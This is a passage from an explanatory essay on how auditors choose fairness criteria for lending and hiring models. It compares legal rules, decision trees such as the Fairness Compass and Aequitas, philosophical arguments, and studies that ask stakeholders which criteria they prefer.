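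State law fills part of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged among other things that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. The duty to audit under Local Law 144 comes from the city, so it does not depend on federal enforcement either. But the city relied on other discrimination laws to deal with bad results, and an employer that publishes a poor impact ratio now faces less risk of federal enforcement. This might even encourage some employers to publish.

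### Uniform rules or a better fit

A fixed statutory measure treats companies alike and prevents them from choosing the one that makes them look best. It also lets a regulator check the arithmetic without first debating what fairness means. These advantages depend on a clear rule about who must be audited and on an agency that reads the audits, and New York had neither. New York's single formula also fits some uses badly, as the median rule for scores shows.

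The Upstart monitorship suited the model it examined far better. The monitor tested the model in production, gave reasons for each threshold, and checked for side effects on other groups. But the work cost up to $1.75 million for one company and relied on that company's willingness to share its data, so a city could hardly audit thousands of employers this way. The monitor also could not force the company to make the most important change.

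A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a common measure from everyone, so that results remain comparable, and letting the auditor add tests that suit the use. It would also need to define coverage by facts an outsider can verify, such as whether software ranks or filters applicants, rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives the result. Contracts need to state how a model's performance will be measured and how much of it the company can be asked to give up. The Upstart agreement required an alternative to maintain the model's "predictiveness" but specified neither. The parties would have found it easier to agree on a figure in 2020, before either side knew which models it would rule out.

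## Choosing a criterion by reasoning from the model's use

When no law or contract specifies a fairness criterion, an auditor can try to derive one from what the model decides and whom its mistakes harm. Several research groups have turned this reasoning into decision trees and questionnaires. A lender and a borrowers' group who disagree about the criterion might still agree that a loan helps the person who gets it, and the right criterion might follow from that. How far this reasoning settles the choice depends on how many of the questions the auditor can answer from the facts of the case.

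### The Fairness Compass

In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), Ruf and Detyniecki, two researchers at the insurer AXA, present a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. Each answer rules out some criteria, and users can record their reasons online for outsiders to read. The loan model from the first section shows how the tree works. The base rates are 60% in group A and 30% in group B, and the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups.

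The user first checks whether a law or company guideline aims to raise a disadvantaged group's share. If one does, accuracy becomes secondary, and the user considers only criteria that compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. The user then chooses between equal proportions and equal numbers. If ten women and two men apply for a job, inviting five women and one man gives equal proportions, while inviting two of each gives equal numbers.

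The user next decides whether the groups' base rates differ and, if so, whether the criterion should reflect the difference. If either answer is no, the user is led to demographic parity, or to a version of it that compares only applicants who are similar in some legitimate respect, such as income. Suppose the user accepts the base rates of 60% and 30% as given.

Ruf and Detyniecki advise against comparing error rates when nobody has a trustworthy record of the true outcome. Their example is recidivism, because a new offence lies in the future and the police may never detect it. Lenders similarly can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The model rejects 620 people in group B, and we only assumed that 60 of them would have repaid. If the true number were 120, the model would be approving only 67% of B's repayers, against 80% of A's, and would fail equalized odds even though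 no recorded repayment had changed. Ruf and Detyniecki nevertheless give lending as a case where auditors can rely on outcomes, so we assume here that the user does.

The user now chooses between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (the true positive rate). Ruf and Detyniecki generally recommend precision when a positive prediction leads to a penalty and recall when it leads to help. For loans they suggest recall, so that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in every group. The user then arrives at equal opportunity if only wrongful rejections matter, or at equalized odds if wrongful approvals matter too. The loan model satisfies both criteria.

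However, this result depends on what the user calls a positive prediction. Many credit models, including Upstart's, predict default. A positive prediction then leads to rejection, which is a penalty, so the general rule recommends precision. Of the applicants the model rejects, 73% in A and 90% in B would have defaulted, so the model fails, even though its decisions are the same under either definition. An auditor who uses the rule should settle which prediction counts as positive before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a party could pick the definition that gives the verdict it wants.

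The Compass also gives an odd answer in the COMPAS dispute. It directs users who distrust arrest records, as Ruf and Detyniecki recommend, to demographic parity, which neither ProPublica nor Northpointe relied on. Because a high-risk label is a penalty, it directs users who trust the records to precision, which supports Northpointe's side.

### Two assumptions about the data

Ruf and Detyniecki take the base-rate question from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), where Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues described two opposing assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data contain no structural bias, so recorded differences between groups are real. "We're all equal" means that the groups do not differ in the quality that matters, so any recorded difference is a bias to correct. An auditor who makes the first assumption can use repayment records to compare similar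 applicants across groups, while one who makes the second will prefer demographic parity, which does not use those records.

People have two different reasons for setting aside a difference in recorded base rates. The records may be wrong, for example because lenders report late payments more often for group B, or they may be right but the difference unjust, for example because employers have long paid members of B less. The Compass accepts either reason for treating the base rates as equal, but the consequences differ. If B's true repayment rate is also 60%, a lender can approve 56% of applicants in B with no more defaults than in A. If the true rate is 30%, approving that many leads to far more defaults than in A.

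Better data could settle whether the records are wrong, but not whether a lender should make allowances for an injustice it did not cause. Equalized odds does not help with the second question because, as *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns, it is liable to miss unfairness when group membership is itself a cause of the difference in qualifications.

### The Aequitas fairness tree

Before releasing Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (*Aequitas*, 2018) asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which one suited their problem, so the team designed a "fairness tree" with policymakers. The city of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (openresearch.amsterdam) also uses a fairness tree to select the criterion.

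The central question in the Aequitas tree is whether the model's decisions will help people or hurt them. The auditor compares false positives if the decisions hurt people and false negatives if they help. Unlike the Compass's rule about precision and recall, this rule does not depend on how the user describes the prediction. An applicant who would repay a loan but is refused one is a false negative if "positive" means approval and a false positive if it means default, so the auditor counts the same people either way.

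The auditor still has to decide whether to divide the number of wrongly refused applicants by the number of repayers or by the number of refused applicants. The loan model passes on the first measure, because wrongly refused applicants make up 20% of repayers in both groups. It fails on the second, because they make up 27% of refused applicants in group A but only 10% in group B, and this time group A has the worse figure.

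In the textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, three of the toolkit's developers, explain that these measures matter to different people. An innocent person wants to know the chance of going to jail, while somebody looking at the people in jail wants to know how many are innocent. In their deliberately extreme example, 10% of the prisoners from each of two groups are innocent. But one group has only 10 innocent members, all of them in jail, while about 1% of the other group's innocent members are in jail. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute were concerned with false positives, so the tree's central question would not have settled it. Rodolfa and colleagues say that the tree cannot supply a single right answer and recommend using it to structure the discussion.

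The tree can also mislead when a programme has few places. One Aequitas audit examined a model that picked 150 people for help to avoid reoffending, from about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Because the programme helped people, Saleiro and colleagues compared reoffending rates among those the model did not pick. The rates were 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which the team reported as a bias. But with so few places, these figures are almost the same as the base rates. Even if all 150 places had gone to African Americans who were going to reoffend, the 5.6% would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. For such programmes, the later textbook chapter recommends comparing recall, which shows whether each group gets help in proportion to its need.

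### FairnessLab: who gains, and who is owed what

Some researchers build a criterion for each case instead of choosing from the standard list. *FairnessLab* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) introduces a web tool for doing this. Users state what the decision-maker gains from each outcome and what the affected people gain or lose. They then name the groups to compare, say which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and choose a rule for distributing it justly. Finally, they decide how much of the decision-maker's gain to give up for fairness.

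The theory comes from Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. For each group g, the auditor calculates the average benefit among people with the same claim:

E(U | J = j, G = g)

U is a person's benefit, which can depend on both the decision and the outcome. J is the characteristic on which the claim rests, such as being able to repay. If everyone has the same claim, the auditor leaves J out. Several standard criteria are special cases that require this average to be equal across groups:

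| Whom the auditor compares | What counts as the benefit | Criterion | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Getting a loan | Demographic parity | 56% | 38% |
| Applicants who would repay | Getting a loan | Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% |
| Approved applicants | Being able to repay | Predictive parity | 86% | 63% |

Writing the criteria this way shows what they assume. Baumann and colleagues point out that equal opportunity treats a loan as equally valuable to everyone who can repay it and leaves out what happens to people who default. It also requires equality even if that leaves both groups worse off. Predictive parity looks odd as a rule about what a lender owes applicants, because the lender's own decision determines who has a claim. It makes more sense as protection against unaffordable loans, which are more common in group B.

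Suppose a loan that the borrower repays is worth 1 to them, a refusal is worth 0, and a default costs the borrower h. With every applicant counted, the average benefits are:

Group A: (480 − 80h) / 1,000

Group B: (240 − 140h) / 1,000

To achieve demographic parity, the lender could raise approvals in B from 380 to 560. Even if it finds all 60 of the repayers it now rejects, the other 120 new loans will go to people who default. B's average benefit then changes by (60 − 120h)/1,000, which is positive only if h is less than 0.5. If a default hurts as much as a repaid loan helps (h = 1), the change meant to help B lowers its average benefit from 0.10 to 0.04.

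Baumann and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical cancer drug. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses 0.8 years if side effects occur and nothing otherwise. On average, the drug is worth taking only if the patient's chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. If a smaller share of minority patients have a chance that high, treating both groups at the same rate may mean giving the drug to minority patients whom it can be expected to harm.

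The user can also replace equality with another rule of justice. Under maximin, which Baumann and colleagues associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the best policy gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit. Prioritarianism counts everyone's benefit but gives extra weight to the worst-off group, and sufficientarianism requires only that every group reach some minimum.

The choice of rule can be expensive for the lender. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared two of these rules on a German credit data set, allowing a different cut-off for each group. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit under the Rawlsian rule, but less than 75% if inequality was removed entirely. The researchers recommend showing stakeholders such trade-offs before they settle on a notion of fairness. This is good advice for designing a model, but it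 is riskier in a third-party audit, because stakeholders who have seen the results know which criterion the model passes and could choose on that basis. An auditor could reduce that risk by demonstrating the trade-offs on a different model.

### Fairness as equality of opportunity

Hoda Heidari and colleagues had earlier linked the standard criteria to theories of equality of opportunity. They held that any benefit not justified by a person's own effort should not depend on circumstances such as race or parents' income. Each criterion then corresponds to a view of what people deserve. Demographic parity fits the view that all applicants deserve a loan equally, and equalized odds fits the view that those who would repay deserve one.

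Heidari and colleagues place both criteria under Rawls's principle about opportunity, which is separate from maximin and requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects whatever their background. They place equal predictive values under luck egalitarianism, which aims to remove the effects of luck that people cannot control. Baumann and colleagues object that the mapping covers only criteria that demand equality, so it leaves out maximin and a guaranteed minimum.

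The mapping gives the parties a more concrete question to argue about. Someone who defends equalized odds for loans has to explain why an applicant should be held responsible for being unable to repay. This is easier to justify for a borrower who has ignored bills for years than for one whose town has lost its main employer.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

All these methods assume that each of the common criteria is appropriate in some situations. The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers eleven criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. He does this by describing a prediction method that seems perfectly fair and checking which criteria it violates.

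Everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random, with its true chance of landing heads printed on it. People then go to room A or room B, also at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on each person's coin as their score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, and room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their numbers imply.

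| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins landing heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the method violates demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and all the other criteria on Hedden's list, even though the rooms have equal base rates. The predictions for room B are worse because its coins' chances of landing heads are closer to 0.5, which makes the flips harder to predict. Nobody's score depends on their room, and no other method would do better.

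Hedden keeps calibration for a reason similar to Kleinberg and colleagues': the same score should not mean different things in different groups. But he does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that violating another criterion can be evidence of unfairness. His argument is about predictions, and a lender can still use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision.

### Replies to Hedden

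Hertweck (2023) gives one reply in *People are not coins*, a summary of a paper she wrote with three colleagues. The number on a coin describes that particular coin, whereas most machine learning models predict what a person will do from how other people with similar data behaved. An applicant who would repay can therefore lose a loan because similar people did not. If one group faces that risk more often than another, its members have a complaint that nobody in Hedden's rooms has.

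A defender of equalized odds can also dispute what the example counts as an error. A coin marked 0.6 may land tails, but heads was still more likely, so predicting heads was not a mistake. If a "positive" is anyone whose coin favours heads, the method classifies everyone correctly and satisfies equalized odds. This definition answers the objection but makes the criterion harder to audit, because the auditor can observe whether a person repaid but not their true chance of repaying.

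In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Another problem with calibration is that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score calibrated for women and for men may still be miscalibrated for young women. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every possible group, because the people who will repay a loan are themselves a group.

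Some philosophers have looked for a condition weaker than calibration that keeps its appeal but doesn't conflict with equalized odds. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it also conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* that another weakened form of calibration, which they call Spanning, is compatible with equalized odds.

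The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates on different grounds. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what a score gives us reason to believe, whereas fairness is mainly about how we treat people. The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate can indicate how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. A court that would rather free several guilty people than jail one innocent person should apply that preference to every group. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants.

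Hellman treats a gap in error rates between groups as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof of it, so she and Hedden are closer than they first appear. A single cut-off can produce the same gap if the groups' risks are distributed differently. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore look for the cause before reporting that the model is unfair.

### ORCAA: arguing over explanations

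ORCAA, an audit firm founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, centres its method on the search for a cause. The California State Assembly's slides, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), set out the steps. The auditor first draws up an "ethical matrix", with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each of their concerns. The auditor then uses colours to mark the most serious risks and designs tests for those.

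The auditor then measures an outcome, such as loan approval, for each protected group. If the differences are small, the auditor concludes that the outcome is fair. If they are large, the parties negotiate over whether some valid factor explains them. If the parties accept one, the auditor adjusts for it and measures again. Otherwise, the auditor concludes that the outcome is unfair. The threshold for a large difference is a separate decision.

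In the loan example the impact ratio is 0.68, which most people would call a large difference. Suppose that 600 applicants in A and 300 in B earn more than a certain amount, and that in both groups the model approves 80% of those above that amount and 20% of those below it. The model still approves 560 and 380 applicants, but the gap disappears once the auditor adjusts for income. The verdict then depends on whether the parties accept income as a valid factor. If they accept the ability to repay instead, the test becomes equalized odds. The valid factor therefore plays the same role as J in FairnessLab.

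The Upstart monitor made the opposite choice when it refused to adjust for creditworthiness. Under ORCAA's method, the parties would have had to discuss that choice openly. But the method as drawn in the slides gives an advantage to whoever wants a favourable result. A company can keep proposing factors until the gap closes, but the process ends at once if the initial gap is small. If B's applicants had better finances than A's, equal approval rates could hide discrimination against B. An auditor can guard against both problems by having the parties agree on the list of factors in advance and applying it even when the unadjusted gap is small.

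One case study in the slides is a settlement over how Meta displayed housing advertisements. The test compared the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it, by race and gender. An independent monitor checked the results against targets that became stricter over time. Using the eligible audience as the baseline was a decision about what could justify a gap, because it meant Meta could not defend one by arguing that some groups were more likely to click.

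### Which questions are factual and which are moral

Most of the questions in these methods combine a factual part with a moral one.

| Question | What evidence can show | What remains a moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the test accept different base rates? | Whether the groups repay at different rates, and why | Whether applicants should bear the effects of past exclusion |
| Are the outcome records good enough? | How many rejected applicants would have repaid | How much error is acceptable, and who should bear the risk |
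| Which factors may explain a gap? | Which factors predict repayment | Which of them applicants should answer for |
| Does the decision help or hurt? | What happens to people after a refusal or a default | How to weigh one harm against the other |
| What distribution is just? | What each rule would cost the lender and each group | Whether to equalize benefits or raise the lowest |

Three parties can accept the same figures for the loan model, understand the case and reason soundly, yet choose different criteria. The lender says it should judge applicants by whether they will repay, so it chooses equal opportunity, which the model passes. A civil rights group argues that past exclusion explains B's lower repayment rate and that the test should not take that rate as given. It chooses demographic parity, which the model fails. A debt charity is most worried that 37% of approved borrowers in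 B default, against 14% in A. It chooses predictive parity, which the model also fails, but here the remedy would be fewer loans to B rather than more.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Ruf and Detyniecki applied the Compass to an invented insurance case, which they call a thought experiment. Saleiro and colleagues used real projects, but they answered the tree's questions themselves. A better test would be to have lenders and borrowers work through the same tree separately, then compare the criteria they reach.

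### What the parties gain by locating the disagreement

Finding where the parties disagree is still useful because it helps identify what evidence to collect, which a general argument about demographic parity would not. If they disagree about whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender can approve a small random sample of the people it would normally turn down and see how many repay. Experts can also estimate the error in the records.

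Written answers also make it harder for a party to contradict itself. A lender that trains its model on repayment records cannot easily tell the auditor that the same records are too unreliable for a fairness test. The civil rights group has to say whether it would still want 560 approvals in B if that meant at least 260 defaults there. Hertweck and colleagues add that publishing the choices and the reasons for them lets outsiders challenge an audit that used an unsuitable criterion.

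Some disagreements also do not affect the result. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?*, a pilot version of the tree from Carnegie Mellon University, tells users who cannot answer a question to follow both branches and rank the criteria they reach. An auditor can do the same when two parties give different answers. If the model fails on both branches, the parties can agree that it needs to change, though they may still disagree about how. If it passes on one and fails on the other, as the loan model does, the auditor can tell them which moral question decides the verdict, but technical expertise gives the auditor no special authority to answer it.

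## Asking stakeholders which criterion they prefer

An auditor who has found the moral question behind a dispute can ask stakeholders about it directly or indirectly. With a direct method, the auditor explains several criteria and asks people which they want. With an indirect method, the auditor asks people to choose between models, or to say how two applicants should fare relative to each other, and infers a criterion from their answers without ever mentioning criteria to them.

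Researchers disagree about whether it works better to ask stakeholders directly which criterion they prefer or to infer it from their judgments of particular cases. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, argue that people often cannot put their idea of fairness into words but can recognise it in particular cases. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, object that indirect methods hide the criteria, so people's choices may not match what they think is fair.

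### Metric elicitation: choosing between models

Gaurush Hiranandani and three colleagues introduced an indirect method called metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). A respondent sees how often two models are right and wrong, and says which model is better. The method assumes that the respondent is, knowingly or not, applying a formula with fixed weights. Each answer narrows the range of weights they could be using.

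The simplest version leaves fairness out. Suppose a respondent scores a loan model like this, where a is an unknown number between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − a) × share of applicants correctly approved + a × share correctly rejected

If an applicant has probability s of repaying, approving them adds (1 − a) × s to the expected score and rejecting them adds a × (1 − s), so approval is better whenever s is greater than a. The weight a is therefore the cut-off the respondent would think best, and the auditor can find a by asking about cut-offs.

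The auditor starts with models that use cut-offs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and asks the respondent to compare each with the next. A respondent who prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5 must have an ideal cut-off between 0 and 0.5, so the auditor discards the upper half and repeats the exercise on the lower half. Five rounds narrow the weight to a range about 0.03 wide.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try metric elicitation with real people. Ten participants compared models for diagnosing cancer. All ten said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that detecting a cancer mattered between 1.8 and 31 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, and for six of the ten it mattered 6 or 7 times as much.

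Each participant then made 15 more comparisons, and the inferred weights predicted between 73% and 100% of their answers. This is encouraging, but Ali and colleagues did not compare the weights with a simpler method. Since everyone cared more about missed cancers, a rule that always picked the model with fewer of them might have done nearly as well.

### Adding fairness to the formula

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness in 2020. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, they assume that the respondent judges a model by a cost of this form:

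cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ × (b₁ × gap in FNR + b₂ × gap in FPR)

FNR and FPR are the error rates across all applicants, and each gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. The a weights show how bad each kind of error is, and the b weights show how bad it is for each error rate to differ between groups. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gaps matter compared with the errors. The fairness part of the formula measures departures from equal opportunity if b₂ is zero, and from equalized odds if both b weights are positive.

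A single choice between two models can show roughly how a respondent weighs a gap between groups against overall error. Suppose that 600 applicants in group A and 300 in group B would repay, as in the earlier loan example. One model rejects 20% of repayers in each group. Another rejects 10% in A and 20% in B, and the two models have the same false positive rates. The second model lowers the overall FNR from 20% to 13.3% but opens a gap of 10 points between the groups. A respondent who prefers the first model must weigh each point of gap more than two-thirds as heavily as each point of overall FNR.

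To find all the weights, the auditor first asks about models that have the same error rates in both groups. The gaps are then zero, so the answers depend only on the a weights. Next, the auditor asks about models that approve everyone or reject everyone in one group, and varies the error rates in the other. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, so the auditor can search for the b weights as before. To find λ, the auditor gives one group the error rates of a coin toss and varies the other group's rates, using the weights already found to choose the comparisons.

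The method requires respondents to apply the same formula to every pair of models, with mistakes only when the two have nearly the same cost. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights accurately in simulations. By the paper's formula, each simulated respondent answered several hundred questions for a yes-or-no decision with two groups, and more than 2,000 with five groups, which would tire a real person. An auditor could accept less precision, but would still need well over a hundred answers from each person.

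The choice of formula also limits which criteria the auditor can find. This formula contains only error rates, so it can express equal opportunity and equalized odds but not demographic parity or predictive parity. The loan model from the first section has equal error rates in both groups, so its fairness cost is zero whatever the respondent's weights. A civil rights group that wanted equal approval rates could answer every question honestly and still see the model pass. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not match what people have in mind.

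One advantage for audits is that the auditor can find a respondent's weights using one model and apply them to another, if the respondent thinks the same trade-offs apply. Stakeholders could then answer before they know how the audited model performs.

### Comparing pairs of people

Jung and colleagues ask about individuals instead. A stakeholder reads the details of two people, say Alice and Bob, who have applied for a loan, and picks one of four answers. The model should treat them alike, it should treat Alice at least as well as Bob, it should treat Bob at least as well as Alice, or it may treat them differently in either direction. If the stakeholder says that Alice should do at least as well as Bob, the answer becomes a constraint on the model:

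P(model approves Bob) − P(model approves Alice) ≤ γ

γ is a tolerance. The answer "alike" adds the same constraint with the names reversed, and the last answer adds none. An algorithm then weights each constraint by the share of stakeholders who want it and looks for the most accurate model that keeps violations below a set limit. An auditor could use the same answers to test a deployed model by running the pairs through it and counting the violations.

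This method does not assume that anyone's preferences are consistent. One stakeholder may want Alice to do at least as well as Bob while another wants the reverse. A model can fully satisfy both only by giving Alice and Bob the same chance, so contradictory answers tend to make the model treat people more alike and predict less accurately. Even a model that rejects everybody satisfies every constraint, because the answers concern only how people fare relative to each other. Jung and colleagues accept this because they distinguish fairness from justice. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

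They tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, without learning who had reoffended, and said whether the model should treat the two alike. The results differed widely between students. For some, the algorithm could remove most of the unfairness they saw with only a little more error, while for others every improvement added a lot of error. The number of pairs a student wanted treated alike explained only part of this difference. Among students who chose about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, and a small fraction of the pairs caused most of the difficulty.

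COMPAS had not scored the students, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the students' answers. The fifty pairs are also a tiny sample of the roughly 17 million in the data set.

### EARN Fairness: explaining the criteria first

EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The researchers, from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu, recruited 18 people who had no background in AI but could be subject to its decisions. The study used a model, built from 1,000 German loan records, that sorted applicants into good and bad credit. Each person spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained eight fairness criteria using text, charts and individual applicants. They then ranked their three favourites, gave their reasons and set tolerances.

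Seven of the 18 people put conditional statistical parity first. This version of demographic parity compares only applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, a test of individual fairness. Two people named both as their first choice. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first choice each, and demographic parity got none. Thirteen people wanted any group comparison to cover combinations such as young women, rather than age and gender separately.

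Supporters of conditional statistical parity said that it compared like with like and judged people on their abilities. One participant objected that age affects people's employment and credit history, so comparing only applicants with the same history would be unfair. The same dispute over which explanations are valid arises in ORCAA's audits. Supporters of the consistency criterion wanted to compare themselves with similar applicants, but five participants worried about how anyone would measure similarity.

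Counterfactual fairness appealed to people who thought that age and gender should make no difference. But the tool changed only an applicant's recorded gender, which is a simpler test than the causal one described in the first section. A model that never uses gender passes this test even if it relies on something closely related to gender. One participant noticed that changing age and gender barely changed the predictions, while the gap between age groups was visible. Some of the support for counterfactual fairness may therefore have been for the simpler test.

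On average, participants accepted a gap of about 9 percentage points between groups. Luo and colleagues describe this as stricter than the law and most practice, but the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, so a 9-point gap can still fail it. For example, approval rates of 40% and 31% give an impact ratio of 0.775, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

As a participant moved a slider to set a tolerance, the criteria the model met turned green and the others turned red. In an audit, a lender could move the slider until its own model passed.

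### How the EARN teams reached agreement

For the second stage, the researchers formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences on different teams. One person did not attend, so the third team had five members. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a criterion.

The first team decided mostly by voting. It eliminated the least popular criteria and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, the members agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and to apply counterfactual fairness if someone complained.

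The members of the second team each presented their preferences, but this didn't change anyone's mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The members finally agreed on conditional statistical parity, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency.

A few members dominated the third team's debate. One of them argued that a model should first remove the influence of age, gender and foreign worker status, and only then consider employment and other qualifications. The team accepted this and put counterfactual fairness ahead of conditional statistical parity.

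All three teams therefore combined a group criterion with an individual one. They had to agree unanimously, and adding someone's favourite criterion was easier than persuading them to give it up. The two kinds of criterion also addressed different worries, about whole groups falling behind and about individuals losing out because of their group. The participants also bore none of the burden of the extra criterion, since they did not have to retrain the model or lend the money.

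An auditor who received one of these agreements would still have to ask what to report if the model met one criterion and failed another. The first team came closest to an answer by reserving counterfactual fairness for complaints. But the teams showed that people without technical training can discuss criteria and agree on a joint proposal within an hour, without the researchers helping them negotiate.

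### Different criteria for different characteristics

In the EARN study, each person ranked criteria for the model as a whole. A later study by the same group, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), let people choose a separate criterion for each characteristic they wanted to protect. It used the same German credit data and involved 30 people without AI expertise. Participants selected and ranked the characteristics that mattered to them, matched each with a criterion and a tolerance, and then reconsidered their ranking. The sessions took nearly two hours.

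The main analysis covers the 26 people who judged fairness by the model's outcomes. They each chose about six of the 20 characteristics in the data. Gender and foreign worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 also chose whether an applicant had a telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependants. Many participants worried about information that seemed irrelevant to repaying a loan, whether or not the law protected it.

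Only six of the 26 used one criterion, or one combination of criteria, throughout. Eight used two, ten used three, and two used four. The table compares their choices with the first choices in the EARN study.

| Criterion | First choices of 18 people in EARN | Choices of 26 people, by characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 31 |
| A criterion of the person's own | Not offered | 28 |
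| Equal opportunity | 1 | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 18 |
| Consistency | 5 | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

People had reasons for switching between criteria. They often chose counterfactual fairness for the age and telephone features because they thought a change in either should not affect the prediction. For foreign-worker status, they most often chose equalized odds, which several participants valued because it covers both creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants. Most of the criteria that people designed themselves combined existing ones.

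Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session, usually by moving one characteristic, and nine said that understanding the criteria took considerable time and effort. Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that people's views develop as they think about fairness. This is plausible, but it also means that an auditor could get different instructions from the same people after half an hour than after two hours.

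Most tolerances were below 6%, although some people accepted up to 40% for a criterion of their own. An auditor who followed these answers literally would need several criteria and tolerances from each person, and would often find the model unfair on at least one criterion.

### Letting people write their own criteria

The researchers excluded the other four recruits' answers because these people judged fairness by the information the model used, not by how its predictions affected different groups. They wanted it to use information that shows whether someone can afford a loan. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but an auditor cannot dismiss stakeholders for thinking about fairness this way.

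*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 people without AI expertise what fairness meant to them before introducing any standard criteria. Participants then turned their ideas into measurable tests, using a tool that let them adapt existing criteria or build new ones. When the tool could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session.

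The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen were standard criteria applied to characteristics the participants had chosen, eight combined standard criteria, and six were new tests of outcomes. The remaining 18, from 12 people, concerned how the model used information. More than half of these prohibited certain inputs, such as gender or telephone ownership. Others limited how much weight an input could have. One participant required the model to give credit history the most weight and to give gender and age none.

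In the two earlier studies, people chose from lists of outcome criteria. When the later study also offered criteria for the model's inputs, two-thirds of participants used them. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the list strongly affects what stakeholders seem to want. It suggests the same about demographic parity, which nobody put first in EARN. In the later study, two people combined it with counterfactual fairness, which was the most common combination.

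A rule about inputs is easy to state but may not achieve its purpose. A lender can remove gender from a model and still approve far fewer women if other inputs are closely related to gender. Checking such a rule also requires access to the model. The study used a simple model whose weights anyone can read, but an auditor of a more complex model would have to estimate how much each input matters.

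Some of the new outcome criteria did not compare groups. Three people wanted a limit on the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly classed as bad risks. Others made the standard comparisons more specific. One compared foreign workers with other applicants, but only among those who had bad credit and wanted fairly short loans.

Participants also had to say how to combine their criteria. Of the 13 who set priorities, eight required a certain number of their criteria to pass, including two who required all of them. The other five required only their most important criteria to pass. These rules are more useful to an auditor than a list of criteria alone, because the auditor can use them to reach a verdict from several results.

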